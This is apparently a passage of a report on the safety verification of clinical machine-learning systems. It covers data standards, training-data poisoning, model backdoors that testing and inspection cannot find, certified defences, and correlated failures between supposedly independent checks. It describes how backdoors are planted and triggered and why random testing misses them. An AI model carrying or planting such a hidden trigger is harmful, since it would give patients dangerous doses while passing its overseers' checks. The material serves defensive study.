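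Three of its provisions bear directly on the broken chain. The manufacturer must write requirements for the data, based on the device's intended use, and link each to a method for judging whether the data are acceptable. It must verify every data set before using it, and keep the set for formal verification separate from those for training and tuning. It must also determine, as part of risk management, whether the data could contribute to a hazardous situation. A hazard analysis that stops at the learned model, as the tables for the insulin system did at first, would not be enough.

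The specification also introduces the term "data of unknown provenance" for previously collected data without adequate records of how it was collected. IEC 62304 has a similar category for software components whose development records are missing. The label should discourage a team from treating an old hospital database as sound merely because others have used it.

An annex describes 17 characteristics of good data, compared with the four properties in AMLAS. Of the 17, authenticity (whether data come from their stated source) and traceability (whether someone can follow their history) matter most for tampering. However, the annex is informative, meaning it creates no obligations. The manufacturer selects the characteristics relevant to its device, sets its own limits and explains the choice, so a company that had never considered an attacker could leave authenticity out.

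One note in the IEC specification could mislead developers of treatment models. The clause lets a manufacturer omit data planning when a learning method does not use data as input, and the note gives reinforcement learning as an example because it generates its own data. A program that learns by playing against itself does generate its own data, but the AI Clinician applied reinforcement learning to hospital records, which contain gaps and errors. The clause would not exempt such a system, but a manufacturer who relied on the note alone would skip the data planning it needs.

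### What explanation methods can contribute

Nobody can trace a requirement to a single weight, so researchers have developed methods that explain a model's output without referring to individual weights. A common one, SHAP, takes the difference between one output and the model's average output and divides it among the inputs. If a model recommends 3.6 units when its average is 1.0, SHAP might attribute 2.4 of the difference to the glucose reading and 0.2 to a recent meal.

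Such methods can reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as the name of the hospital, or that a requirement is doubtful. Festor and colleagues used SHAP to find which patients had received the treatment that the researchers had labelled unsafe. In scenario A, clinicians had more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower blood lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The doctors may have been tolerating a low reading in patients who were otherwise fairly well. This possibility is a reason to re-examine the requirement before penalising a model for doing the same.

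But an explanation describes what the model does, and verification has to compare that with what it should do. Suppose a model trained on corrupted data doubles every dose. It now recommends 7.2 units against an average of 2.0, and SHAP attributes 4.8 of the difference to the glucose reading and 0.4 to the meal. Because every contribution has doubled, a chart of relative importance would look the same for the safe model and the dangerous one. A model backdoor would be even harder to find this way, because explanations of ordinary cases don't show what the model does when the backdoor is triggered.

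Hawkins and colleagues treat interpretability as a "soft constraint", which belongs among the safety requirements only if the team can link it to a safety outcome. The NHS supplement recommends deciding this case by case. A model simple enough to read can provide such a link. If insulin's strength appears in the model as a single number, a reviewer can see that it is 1.25, compare it with the 2.5 a doctor measured in the patient, and reject the model before anyone uses it.

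## Data integrity: why a good test score does not show clean training data

A model can do well on held-back test cases even after training-data poisoning, because whoever tampers with the records can choose changes that don't affect the score. Teams usually take a good score to mean that the records were sound. This is reasonable for ruling out accidental faults that spoil many records, since such faults tend to lower the score, but not for ruling out poisoning.

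Poisoning takes three main forms. General degradation makes the model worse for everyone. A targeted error makes it wrong about one group of patients or one subject. A model backdoor makes it wrong only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, so whoever planted it can cause a wrong answer at will. Bias and honest mistakes can produce some of the same effects:

| Cause | Insulin example | Who gets a wrong dose | Test score |
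|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Someone scrambles a tenth of the recorded doses | Patients of every kind | Usually falls |
| Targeted error | Someone makes insulin look weaker in the records of people with kidney disease | People with kidney disease | Falls slightly or not at all |
| Model backdoor | Someone adds records in which a rare pattern of readings goes with a large dose | Anyone whose readings contain the pattern | Does not fall |
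| Bias | The records include very few people with kidney disease | People with kidney disease | Falls slightly or not at all |
| Honest mislabelling | One clinic enters doses under the wrong patients | Mostly patients like that clinic's | Depends on the clinic's share of the records |

A model can be wrong about every patient in a small group and still score well, because those patients add few errors to the total, as with the rare disease in the NHS guidance.

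### Telling poisoning from bias and honest mistakes

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case of bias that involved no tampering. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a calculation that adjusted for race, and the adjustment delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022. If someone had altered the records used to train a transplant model to the same effect, the model's output would have looked much the same.

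The review's opening scenario depends on this resemblance. An insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups. The hospitals already know of disparities in care, so the errors raise no alarm. Although the scenario is invented, the difficulty it describes is real, because a model's behaviour shows which patients it fails but not why.

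Honest mistakes often follow a mechanical pattern. If a clinic recorded glucose in milligrams per decilitre while everyone else used millimoles per litre, its values would all be about 18 times too large. Scattered errors that all push the dose in one direction are more suspicious. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a careful tamperer could imitate a unit error and a badly designed form could skew every answer the same way. To establish whether the errors were deliberate, someone has to compare the training records with the originals and find out who changed them and when.

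The remedy depends on the cause. A team can reduce bias by collecting more records from the neglected group, and can correct a labelling mistake once it finds the source. After tampering, it has to distrust everything the same person could reach, including the test data, and that person may still be at work. But a hospital does not need to know the cause before it withdraws the model, because the wrong dose is equally dangerous in all three cases.

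Privacy law can slow such an investigation. Signs of poisoning may appear only when someone compares records across many patients or hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues argue that many institutions avoid large comparisons of identifiable records for fear of breaking American or European rules. They describe the obstacles as practical, since both sets of rules allow some processing for security. The problem is greater in federated learning, where each hospital trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so nobody can inspect the whole training set.

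### Why random testing misses a backdoor

Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in one input in a million. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 randomly chosen test cases is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of including it, the team would need roughly three million cases. Even then, the evidence would be a single wrong dose. A model that is 97 per cent accurate makes 300 other errors in every 10,000 cases, so nobody would have a reason to examine that one. An attacker could also choose a pattern that never occurs naturally, and then no number of ordinary cases would help.

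A test can score a backdoored model above a sound one if the test data come from the same altered records, as in the earlier safety-case example. If 250 of 100,000 records are poisoned and the team holds back a random tenth for testing, about 25 of the 10,000 test cases will be poisoned too. The test will count a backdoored model's dangerous doses as correct in those cases and a sound model's safe doses as wrong, which lowers the sound model's score by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the models otherwise perform equally, a team that picks the higher scorer will choose the backdoored model.

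Testing on cases from an unconnected hospital removes that perverse reward and is a good way to find general degradation and many targeted errors. It is much less effective at detecting a backdoor, because the second hospital's cases are no more likely to contain the trigger.

### Medical misinformation in language models

In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published one of the best-known medical experiments on data poisoning, a study of large language models by Alber, Yang and colleagues. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US government's healthcare quality agency, AHRQ, describes a simulated attack that planted false medical information in a popular training set. The set was The Pile, according to TechSpot, and the false text covered three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery.

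In one experiment, the team replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001 per cent, with misinformation about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the team as saying that the false text came to 2,000 articles, cost five dollars to generate, and led to a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content.

The increase is modest, though large for so small a share of the text. If it is relative, a model that would have given 100 harmful answers now gives about 105. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the experiment, adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, so the figure may not apply to the questions patients usually ask.

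The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, and NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models could not detect the poisoning. This is to be expected with a targeted error, because a benchmark covers many subjects and false information about vaccines affects few of the answers.

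Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems*, propose, among other measures, testing models on complex cases and management plans. They argue that a poisoned model can answer exam questions correctly but is more likely to reveal faulty reasoning on these harder tasks. That is plausible for a model that has learned false medical information, though they cite no experiment in which such a test exposed a poisoned model. The tests would also miss a backdoored model if no case contained the trigger, because the model would reason normally without it.

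Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between things such as drugs and diseases. The filter caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, and 81.3 per cent of what it flagged was harmful. In a test with 1,000 harmful passages, those rates mean it would miss 81 and wrongly flag about 211 harmless ones. Harmful passages would probably be rarer in everyday use than in the test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

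The filter's main strength is that the facts in its graph do not come from the model's training data, so an attacker would have to corrupt both. But the filter can check only what the graph contains. A graph can record that insulin lowers glucose, but not that a particular patient needs 3.6 units rather than 7.2. The filter also leaves the poisoned model unchanged.

Clinical developers seldom train a language model from scratch. They usually fine-tune one that somebody else has trained, adjusting it with a smaller set of examples, and this gives an attacker a second opportunity to corrupt it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in *Nature Communications* in October 2025, studies this route. An earlier case study in breast cancer, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, points out that researchers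 tend to share the parameters of trained models, and that some shared clinical models were trained on de-identified health records. A poisoned model could therefore reach hospitals that never handled the corrupted data.

### How many poisoned records an attack needs

Many people assume that a large data set dilutes poisoned records, and for a simple average it does. If 250 of 100,000 records falsely show that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 1.25 mmol/L, and the rest correctly show 2.5, the average is 2.497, which is too close to 2.5 for a patient to notice the difference.

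Diluting poisoned records with clean ones works much less well against a backdoor. The clean records do not contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against what the model learns about it from the poisoned records. A flexible model can learn the ordinary rule from the clean records and the exception from the poisoned ones.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this point. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, and trained three models for each of 24 combinations, 72 in total. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but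 write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the successful attacks produced rises above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, so a safety argument based on the percentage of bad data would have been misleading.

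The same pattern held in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models also kept their ordinary abilities and mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger.

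None of these behaviours was clinical. The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but a clinician would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, which might include a plausible but dangerous change in a dose, need more poisoned data. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived safety training, but Souly and colleagues note that those researchers had not planted them in the first stage.

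### The evidence behind "100 to 500 samples"

Drawing on 41 studies, Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model whatever the size of its data set, with attacks typically succeeding at least 60 per cent of the time. They estimate that detecting the poisoning commonly takes 6 to 12 months and sometimes years.

The review reports no new experiments. It describes its eight clinical scenarios, which range from radiology to the allocation of transplant organs, as hypothetical. Its confidence ratings are medium for five scenarios and low for three. A high rating would have required direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

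The supporting table is weaker than it looks. It lists clinical uses beside each type of model, but the experiments mostly used general benchmarks:

- The first row covers language models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the range that Souly and colleagues tested, but it cites a different study from 2023. According to Souly and colleagues, that study attacked a model called T5 and needed only 100 examples to give chosen phrases a negative meaning.
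- The two rows on medical images cite general papers on backdoors from 2018 and 2019. One of these rows concerns vision transformers, a design that researchers introduced only in 2020, so the 2018 paper cannot have tested it. A note to the table points to further studies in a supplement.
- The row on scheduling and workflow rests on simulated environments.

The lower limit of 100 also depends on the setting. One hundred poisoned examples were enough when fine-tuning T5, but 100 poisoned documents were not enough in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. These figures are at most a rough guide for a dosing model that learns from tables of glucose readings.

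The review's detection delays are expert judgements, and they vary within the paper. The abstract gives 6 to 12 months, a later passage gives 6 to 24 months, and the conclusion gives "often 12-24+ months". No attack on a clinical model has been documented, so there is no actual delay to measure.

The review is right that a low percentage of bad records is not reassuring. A larger data set also weakens the spot checks discussed earlier. If 250 records are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one in a set of 10,000 records, but only about a 5 per cent chance in a set of a million.

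### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A tester who cannot find a backdoor by running cases might examine the model itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can also fail. The attacker they consider is the person or company that trains the model, perhaps under contract to a hospital, rather than someone who alters hospital records.

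Their first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a hidden check for a valid signature in the input. The model gives the answer the trainer wants when it finds one and otherwise behaves exactly as before. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find such an input by testing. This guarantee holds only against an inspector who can run the model but cannot look inside it, since someone reading the code might notice the check.

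The second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has the model's design, its parameters and its training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn from random features. Such an algorithm compares each input with a large set of randomly drawn patterns, then learns how much weight to give each comparison. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and cheats only when drawing the random patterns. The rigged patterns look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret.

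The theorem relies on three assumptions:

1. The trainer is malicious and controls either the finished model or the random numbers behind it.
2. Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer. Most modern cryptography depends on the same kind of assumption.
3. For the stronger result, the model belongs to the specific family that learns from random features.

"Undetectable" therefore means that no feasible computation can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. The theorem does not show that any clinical product has such a backdoor, or that every kind of model could hide one from an inspector with full access. But if a hospital distrusts the trainer, a clean inspection alone cannot restore trust. The hospital could instead supply the random numbers or ask someone else to repeat the training, either of which would remove the opportunity that the second construction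 needs.

An attacker who can only tamper with records has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. The attack works only if ordinary training learns the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

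Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was easy, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule a hard cryptographic problem.

This result can help a team that has found a backdoor to reconstruct it and block every input that could trigger it, but it would not help a team discover a backdoor it did not suspect. The defender needs full access to the model and a supply of inputs already marked as containing the trigger or not. A manufacturer would have these only after an incident or a successful search. The argument also does not cover attackers who craft the training inputs themselves to suit a secret key.

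### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a partial answer to the 2022 theorem. It shows that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it and without seeing the model's code or parameters. The defender avoids running the model directly on the suspicious input and instead works out the answer from its outputs on other, randomly chosen inputs.

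The insulin rule gives a simple illustration. At a reading of 12 mmol/L, the correct dose is (12 − 6) / 2.5 = 2.4 units. Suppose a backdoor makes the model recommend a fatal dose at exactly 12.0 and nowhere else. Because the rule is a straight line above the target, the dose at 12 is halfway between the doses at 10 and 14:

(1.6 + 3.2) / 2 = 2.4 units.

The readings 9 and 15 give 1.2 and 3.6 units, which also average 2.4. The defender uses several random pairs, discards any result that disagrees with most of the others, and so gets the correct dose without showing the model the trigger.

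This works only because the true relationship is a straight line, so the answers at different points constrain one another. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues stress that their defence depends on properties of the true answers, not of the model. Teams often use a learned model because nobody knows the true relationship, and real glucose responses depend on meals, exercise and earlier insulin in ways that a straight line does not capture. The defence in this illustration would also fail against a model that had learned to double every dose, since the average of two doubled doses is itself doubled.

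### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, take another approach, which gives a firm guarantee against a limited number of false records without requiring anyone to identify them. It has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of several groups. It uses only the content of that record, so adding or removing one record never moves another.
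2. The team trains a separate model on each group.
3. For each new patient, all the models vote, and the most common answer wins.

Suppose 250 models examine a photograph of a patient's retina, and 180 vote to refer the patient to a specialist while 70 vote against. Adding or removing one training record affects one group, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches sides and the gap shrinks by two votes. After 54 such changes the vote is still 126 to 124. A 55th could produce a tie at 125, and the rule for breaking ties might favour the wrong side. The calculation is

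(180 − 70 − 1) / 2 = 54.5, rounded down to 54.

So 54 added or deleted records cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the altered version may be assigned to a different group. The guarantee therefore covers only 27 altered records.

The guarantee also works in reverse, which is how a hospital would use it. If the installed models vote 180 to 70 on a patient and the attacker inserted no more than 54 records, models trained without those records would have reached the same decision. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this protection extends to backdoors only if the trigger cannot fool models trained on clean data. For example, the vote offers no defence against a sticker on the lens that would mislead those models too.

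The cost is accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on three public sets of images:

| Training images | Number of models | Accuracy of the vote | Added or deleted images tolerated, for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
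| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | None, as the vote is wrong more than half the time |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

With 250 models, each learned from about 200 photographs and was right only 35 per cent of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 56 per cent, which would still be useless in a clinic. Adding models can also reduce protection, as it did for the photographs and traffic signs, because weak models disagree and the vote is closer. A vote of 180 to 70 is therefore typical of an easy task. For handwritten digits, the guarantee covers more poisoned examples than the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' study, but for photographs it covers far fewer. Medical images are probably closer to the photographs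 in difficulty.

The drawback is much smaller if the team can trust the images and only their labels are in doubt. All the models can then learn general visual features from the whole unlabelled collection, and only the labels have to stay in separate groups. On the photographs, 250 models reached 90.33 per cent accuracy, and the predictions for at least half the test images were guaranteed to withstand up to 124 changed labels. A hospital could come close to these conditions by taking scans straight from its archive and hiring outside experts to label them. The guarantee would no longer apply if someone also tampered with the archive.

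Even a wide margin leaves several risks. The guarantee is only that clean data would have given the same answer, which may still be wrong. It no longer holds once the number of false records exceeds the limit. For example, a clinic that supplied 5,000 records in the wrong units would put about 20 of them in each of 250 groups and could mislead every model. The guarantee also does not protect the training program, the stored model files or the readings the models receive in use. If all 250 models are fine-tuned from one downloaded model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

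Because the method counts votes for separate answers, a team using it for dosing would have to divide doses into bands, perhaps half a unit wide. If 100 models then recommended 3.5 units and 90 recommended 4.0, the margin would be only ten votes and the guarantee would cover four records, even though the two doses may be almost equally safe.

Later work has improved the partition-and-vote method but has not removed its main drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each piece in several models, which strengthens the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence could withstand. If the conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from few records, partition and vote is already within a constant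 factor of that limit. Large gains would then have to come from models that need less data or from keeping false records out of the training set.

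## Independence: when two checks fail together

Voting among models trained on separate records protects a patient because one false record can mislead only one model. Much of medical safety similarly depends on a second check catching what the first one misses. But when two or more checks share a weakness, a single cause can make them all fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Independent verification tries to avoid this by using people, methods or data that do not share the developer's likely errors.

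### Four kinds of independence

Two checks can be independent in one respect and dependent in another:

| Kind | What differs | Insulin example | A fault that could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Who does the checking | A second team tests the model | Both teams believe the same wrong value for insulin's strength |
| Method | How they check | A reviewer recalculates doses with the hand-written rule | Both calculations start from the same false glucose reading |
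| Data | Where the evidence comes from | The test cases come from an unconnected hospital | Both hospitals use the same faulty type of sensor |
| Design | How the safeguards in the product work | A second model of another type recommends its own dose | Both models learned from the same altered records |

Independence requirements in safety standards mostly concern people. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, calls for assessors from outside the team, then the department, then the organisation, as the consequences of failure grow. IEC 60601-1, which covers medical electrical equipment, bars designers from taking responsibility for validating their own design. IEC 62304 does not require a separate tester, but software can qualify for a lower safety class if the design includes an independent safeguard outside it.

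IEC PAS 63621 requires the separate verification data set mentioned earlier, but a separate set is not necessarily independent. In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators issued principles that go further, asking developers to consider patients, equipment and sites that the training and test sets share. None of these documents requires a manufacturer to check a learned model by two different methods.

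### The second dose calculation in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy has the best-established independent check in medicine. Planning software calculates the dose each part of the body will receive and how much radiation the machine must deliver. Before treatment, a physicist usually recalculates the dose from the same plan with a second program, and investigates if the results differ by more than a few per cent. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine published guidance on such checks in 2011 and 2021. Because different people wrote the second program, often with a different algorithm, it can reveal a programming error in the first or a plan damaged in transfer.

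Both programs still need measurements of the machine's beam. Staff at a hospital in Springfield, Missouri, measured a new machine's narrow beams with a detector that was too large, and as a result the hospital overdosed 76 patients by about 50% between 2004 and 2009. A second calculation based on the same measurements would have repeated the error and agreed with the first, but a measurement by an outside laboratory with its own detector would not have repeated it.

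Machine-learning models now outline tumours and organs, propose treatment plans and predict which plans will fail a quality check. Suppose a planning model and a checking model both learned from one hospital's past plans, which routinely gave too little radiation to the edge of a certain kind of tumour. The planning model would repeat the error, and the checking model would score the result as normal. This would happen even if different companies had built the two models.

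Recalculating the dose from physics is still useful here, because the equations describe how radiation travels through tissue and are not learned from past patients. But the recalculation only checks whether the planned machine settings would produce the planned dose. If a learned model has outlined the wrong tissue, the two calculations will agree on the dose even though the plan targets the wrong place. To catch that error, the hospital needs a different check, such as having a clinician draw the outline before seeing the model's.

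The insulin system could have a similar second calculation, using the hand-written rule and an insulin strength that a doctor measured in the patient. This would catch the error if the model recommended 7.2 units instead of 3.6 at a true glucose of 15 mmol/L, but it would not catch a false reading of 15, because both calculations would use that reading.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose each of two checks misses one error in 100, so p = 0.01. If they fail independently, both miss the same error with probability p² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If their failures have a correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always fail together, the probability is

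p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.3 this gives 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00307, or about one in 326.

| Correlation ρ | Both checks miss the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,025 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 917 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 326 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 142 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

If two checks each miss 1 per cent of errors, a correlation of 0.01 between their misses roughly doubles the rate at which both miss the same error. Few studies could distinguish a correlation that small from zero. At a correlation of 0.3, the second check misses 31 per cent of the errors that the first has missed, compared with 1 per cent if the checks were independent.

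A manufacturer claiming independence therefore has to show that the correlation is extremely small, which testing can seldom do. By the rule of thumb used earlier for failure rates, a team would need to run about 30,000 genuine errors through both checks, without one double miss, to support a claim that both miss the same error at most once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the extreme reliability demanded of life-critical software, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

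The formula describes errors that arise by chance. An attacker who can test both checks in advance will look for an error that both miss. For that error, the probability that both checks fail is 1, regardless of how their failures are correlated on ordinary cases.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test of that assumption. (This is the Leveson who later investigated the Therac-25.)

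Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They agreed not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared every output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

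Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Based on the individual failure rates, the expected number if failures were independent was about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry, not to the specification. The programmers had not copied one another, since the shared faults found in the first analysis involved both universities.

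Proponents of multi-version programming objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Their original claim covered only one problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by inexperienced programmers. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but not the possibility that voting among versions helps.

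In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting configurations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs in all three languages, from several of the tools, contained the same geometric mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

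Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so the improvement among them was modest. Voting can remove an error peculiar to one program, but not one that most of the group shares.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

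The largest measurements of shared errors between learned models come from language models answering test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give a third. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

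That last result complicates the choice of a second check, because the obvious choice is the best available model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for models that judge other models' answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for models from a single provider. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker one with openly published parameters. The experiment does not identify the cause.

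A less accurate second check can therefore be the better one. For checks that miss errors at different rates p and q, the joint probability becomes

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose the first check misses 1 per cent of errors. If a second check also misses 1 per cent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.42, both miss one error in 235. If the second check misses 5 per cent but the correlation is only 0.07, both miss about one in 500. These correlations come from a different task, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and independence but do not predict how clinical models would perform.

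*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation comes from the events themselves, which makes it less worrying, because forecasters who all sensibly expect the likely outcome will all be wrong when the unlikely one occurs. The gap between models and people is therefore more informative than the models' correlation alone.

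Medical evidence is thinner and mixed. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, most of them with X-rays or other scans. A surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed every grade. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, compared with about six expected if each had failed independently at the overall rate of 79 per cent. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. Eleven of the 32 cases were multiple-choice, and on nine of those most of the systems picked the same wrong option, so a second opinion from another company's system would often have confirmed the mistake.

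Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4 per cent of pass-or-fail results, against 66.8 per cent expected by chance, a correlation of about 0.23. The study used only 32 cases, and the researchers chose cases with features they expected to mislead such systems, which makes shared failures more likely. The results show that systems from different vendors can fail on the same cases, but not how often they do so in ordinary practice.

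*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that groups of three language models were no safer than their best member, and that sometimes all three gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. By contrast, *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared several models' 100 worst-scoring cases on a medical benchmark and found little overlap. Shared failure seems to depend heavily on the task, so a hospital has to measure it on the cases and models it intends to use.

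Even then, measuring pairs is not enough when there are more than two checks. Suppose three checks each miss 20 errors in 1,000, and each pair misses 10 of the same ones. Two quite different situations fit these figures:

| | Errors all three miss | Errors exactly two miss | Missed if any one check can stop the dose | Missed if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
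| Situation B | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Situations A and B have identical pairwise correlations, but in B a rule that lets any one check stop the dose catches everything, and majority voting is three times worse than in A. The designer therefore has to count the joint failures directly and choose the rule based on those counts.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures the size of the effect. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on 2.1 per cent. The count of 17 is small, and an error in the answer key would also look like a universal failure. Still, neither voting among the models nor a rule for choosing between them could have answered any of the 17 correctly.

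### Test sets and hospitals that share a source

When training data is corrupted, checks most often fail together because the test set was drawn from the same altered source, as in the earlier example of 250 poisoned records. Having a different team run the test would not fix this, because that team would grade the model against the same false answers.

Models that differ in design can easily be mistaken for checks that rely on independent data. The slides *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor* (Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) describe the output of a hypertension predictor trained on records from Bradford as an "independent second opinion" on the patient. The team trained several kinds of model and got the best results by combining them, which gives some independence of design. But the models all learned from the same records, with gaps filled in the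 same way, so a systematic error in those records would affect them all. The doctor and the predictor may also both use the same patient record at the bedside. If it contains an old weight, both opinions will be based on the same error.

Hospitals that look like separate test sites may not be independent. General practices across England shared the QRISK2 fault because they used the same record system, whose translation of diagnosis codes was faulty. A researcher who compared the automatic scores at two of those practices would have found them consistent. Models can also share a fault. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone poisons a vendor's base model and 50 to 200 institutions then adapt it. Each institution would see only its own few errors and could not use the others as a clean comparison.

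A standard formula shows how quickly shared sources erode the evidence. If n sites each report a result, and the errors in any two results have correlation ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

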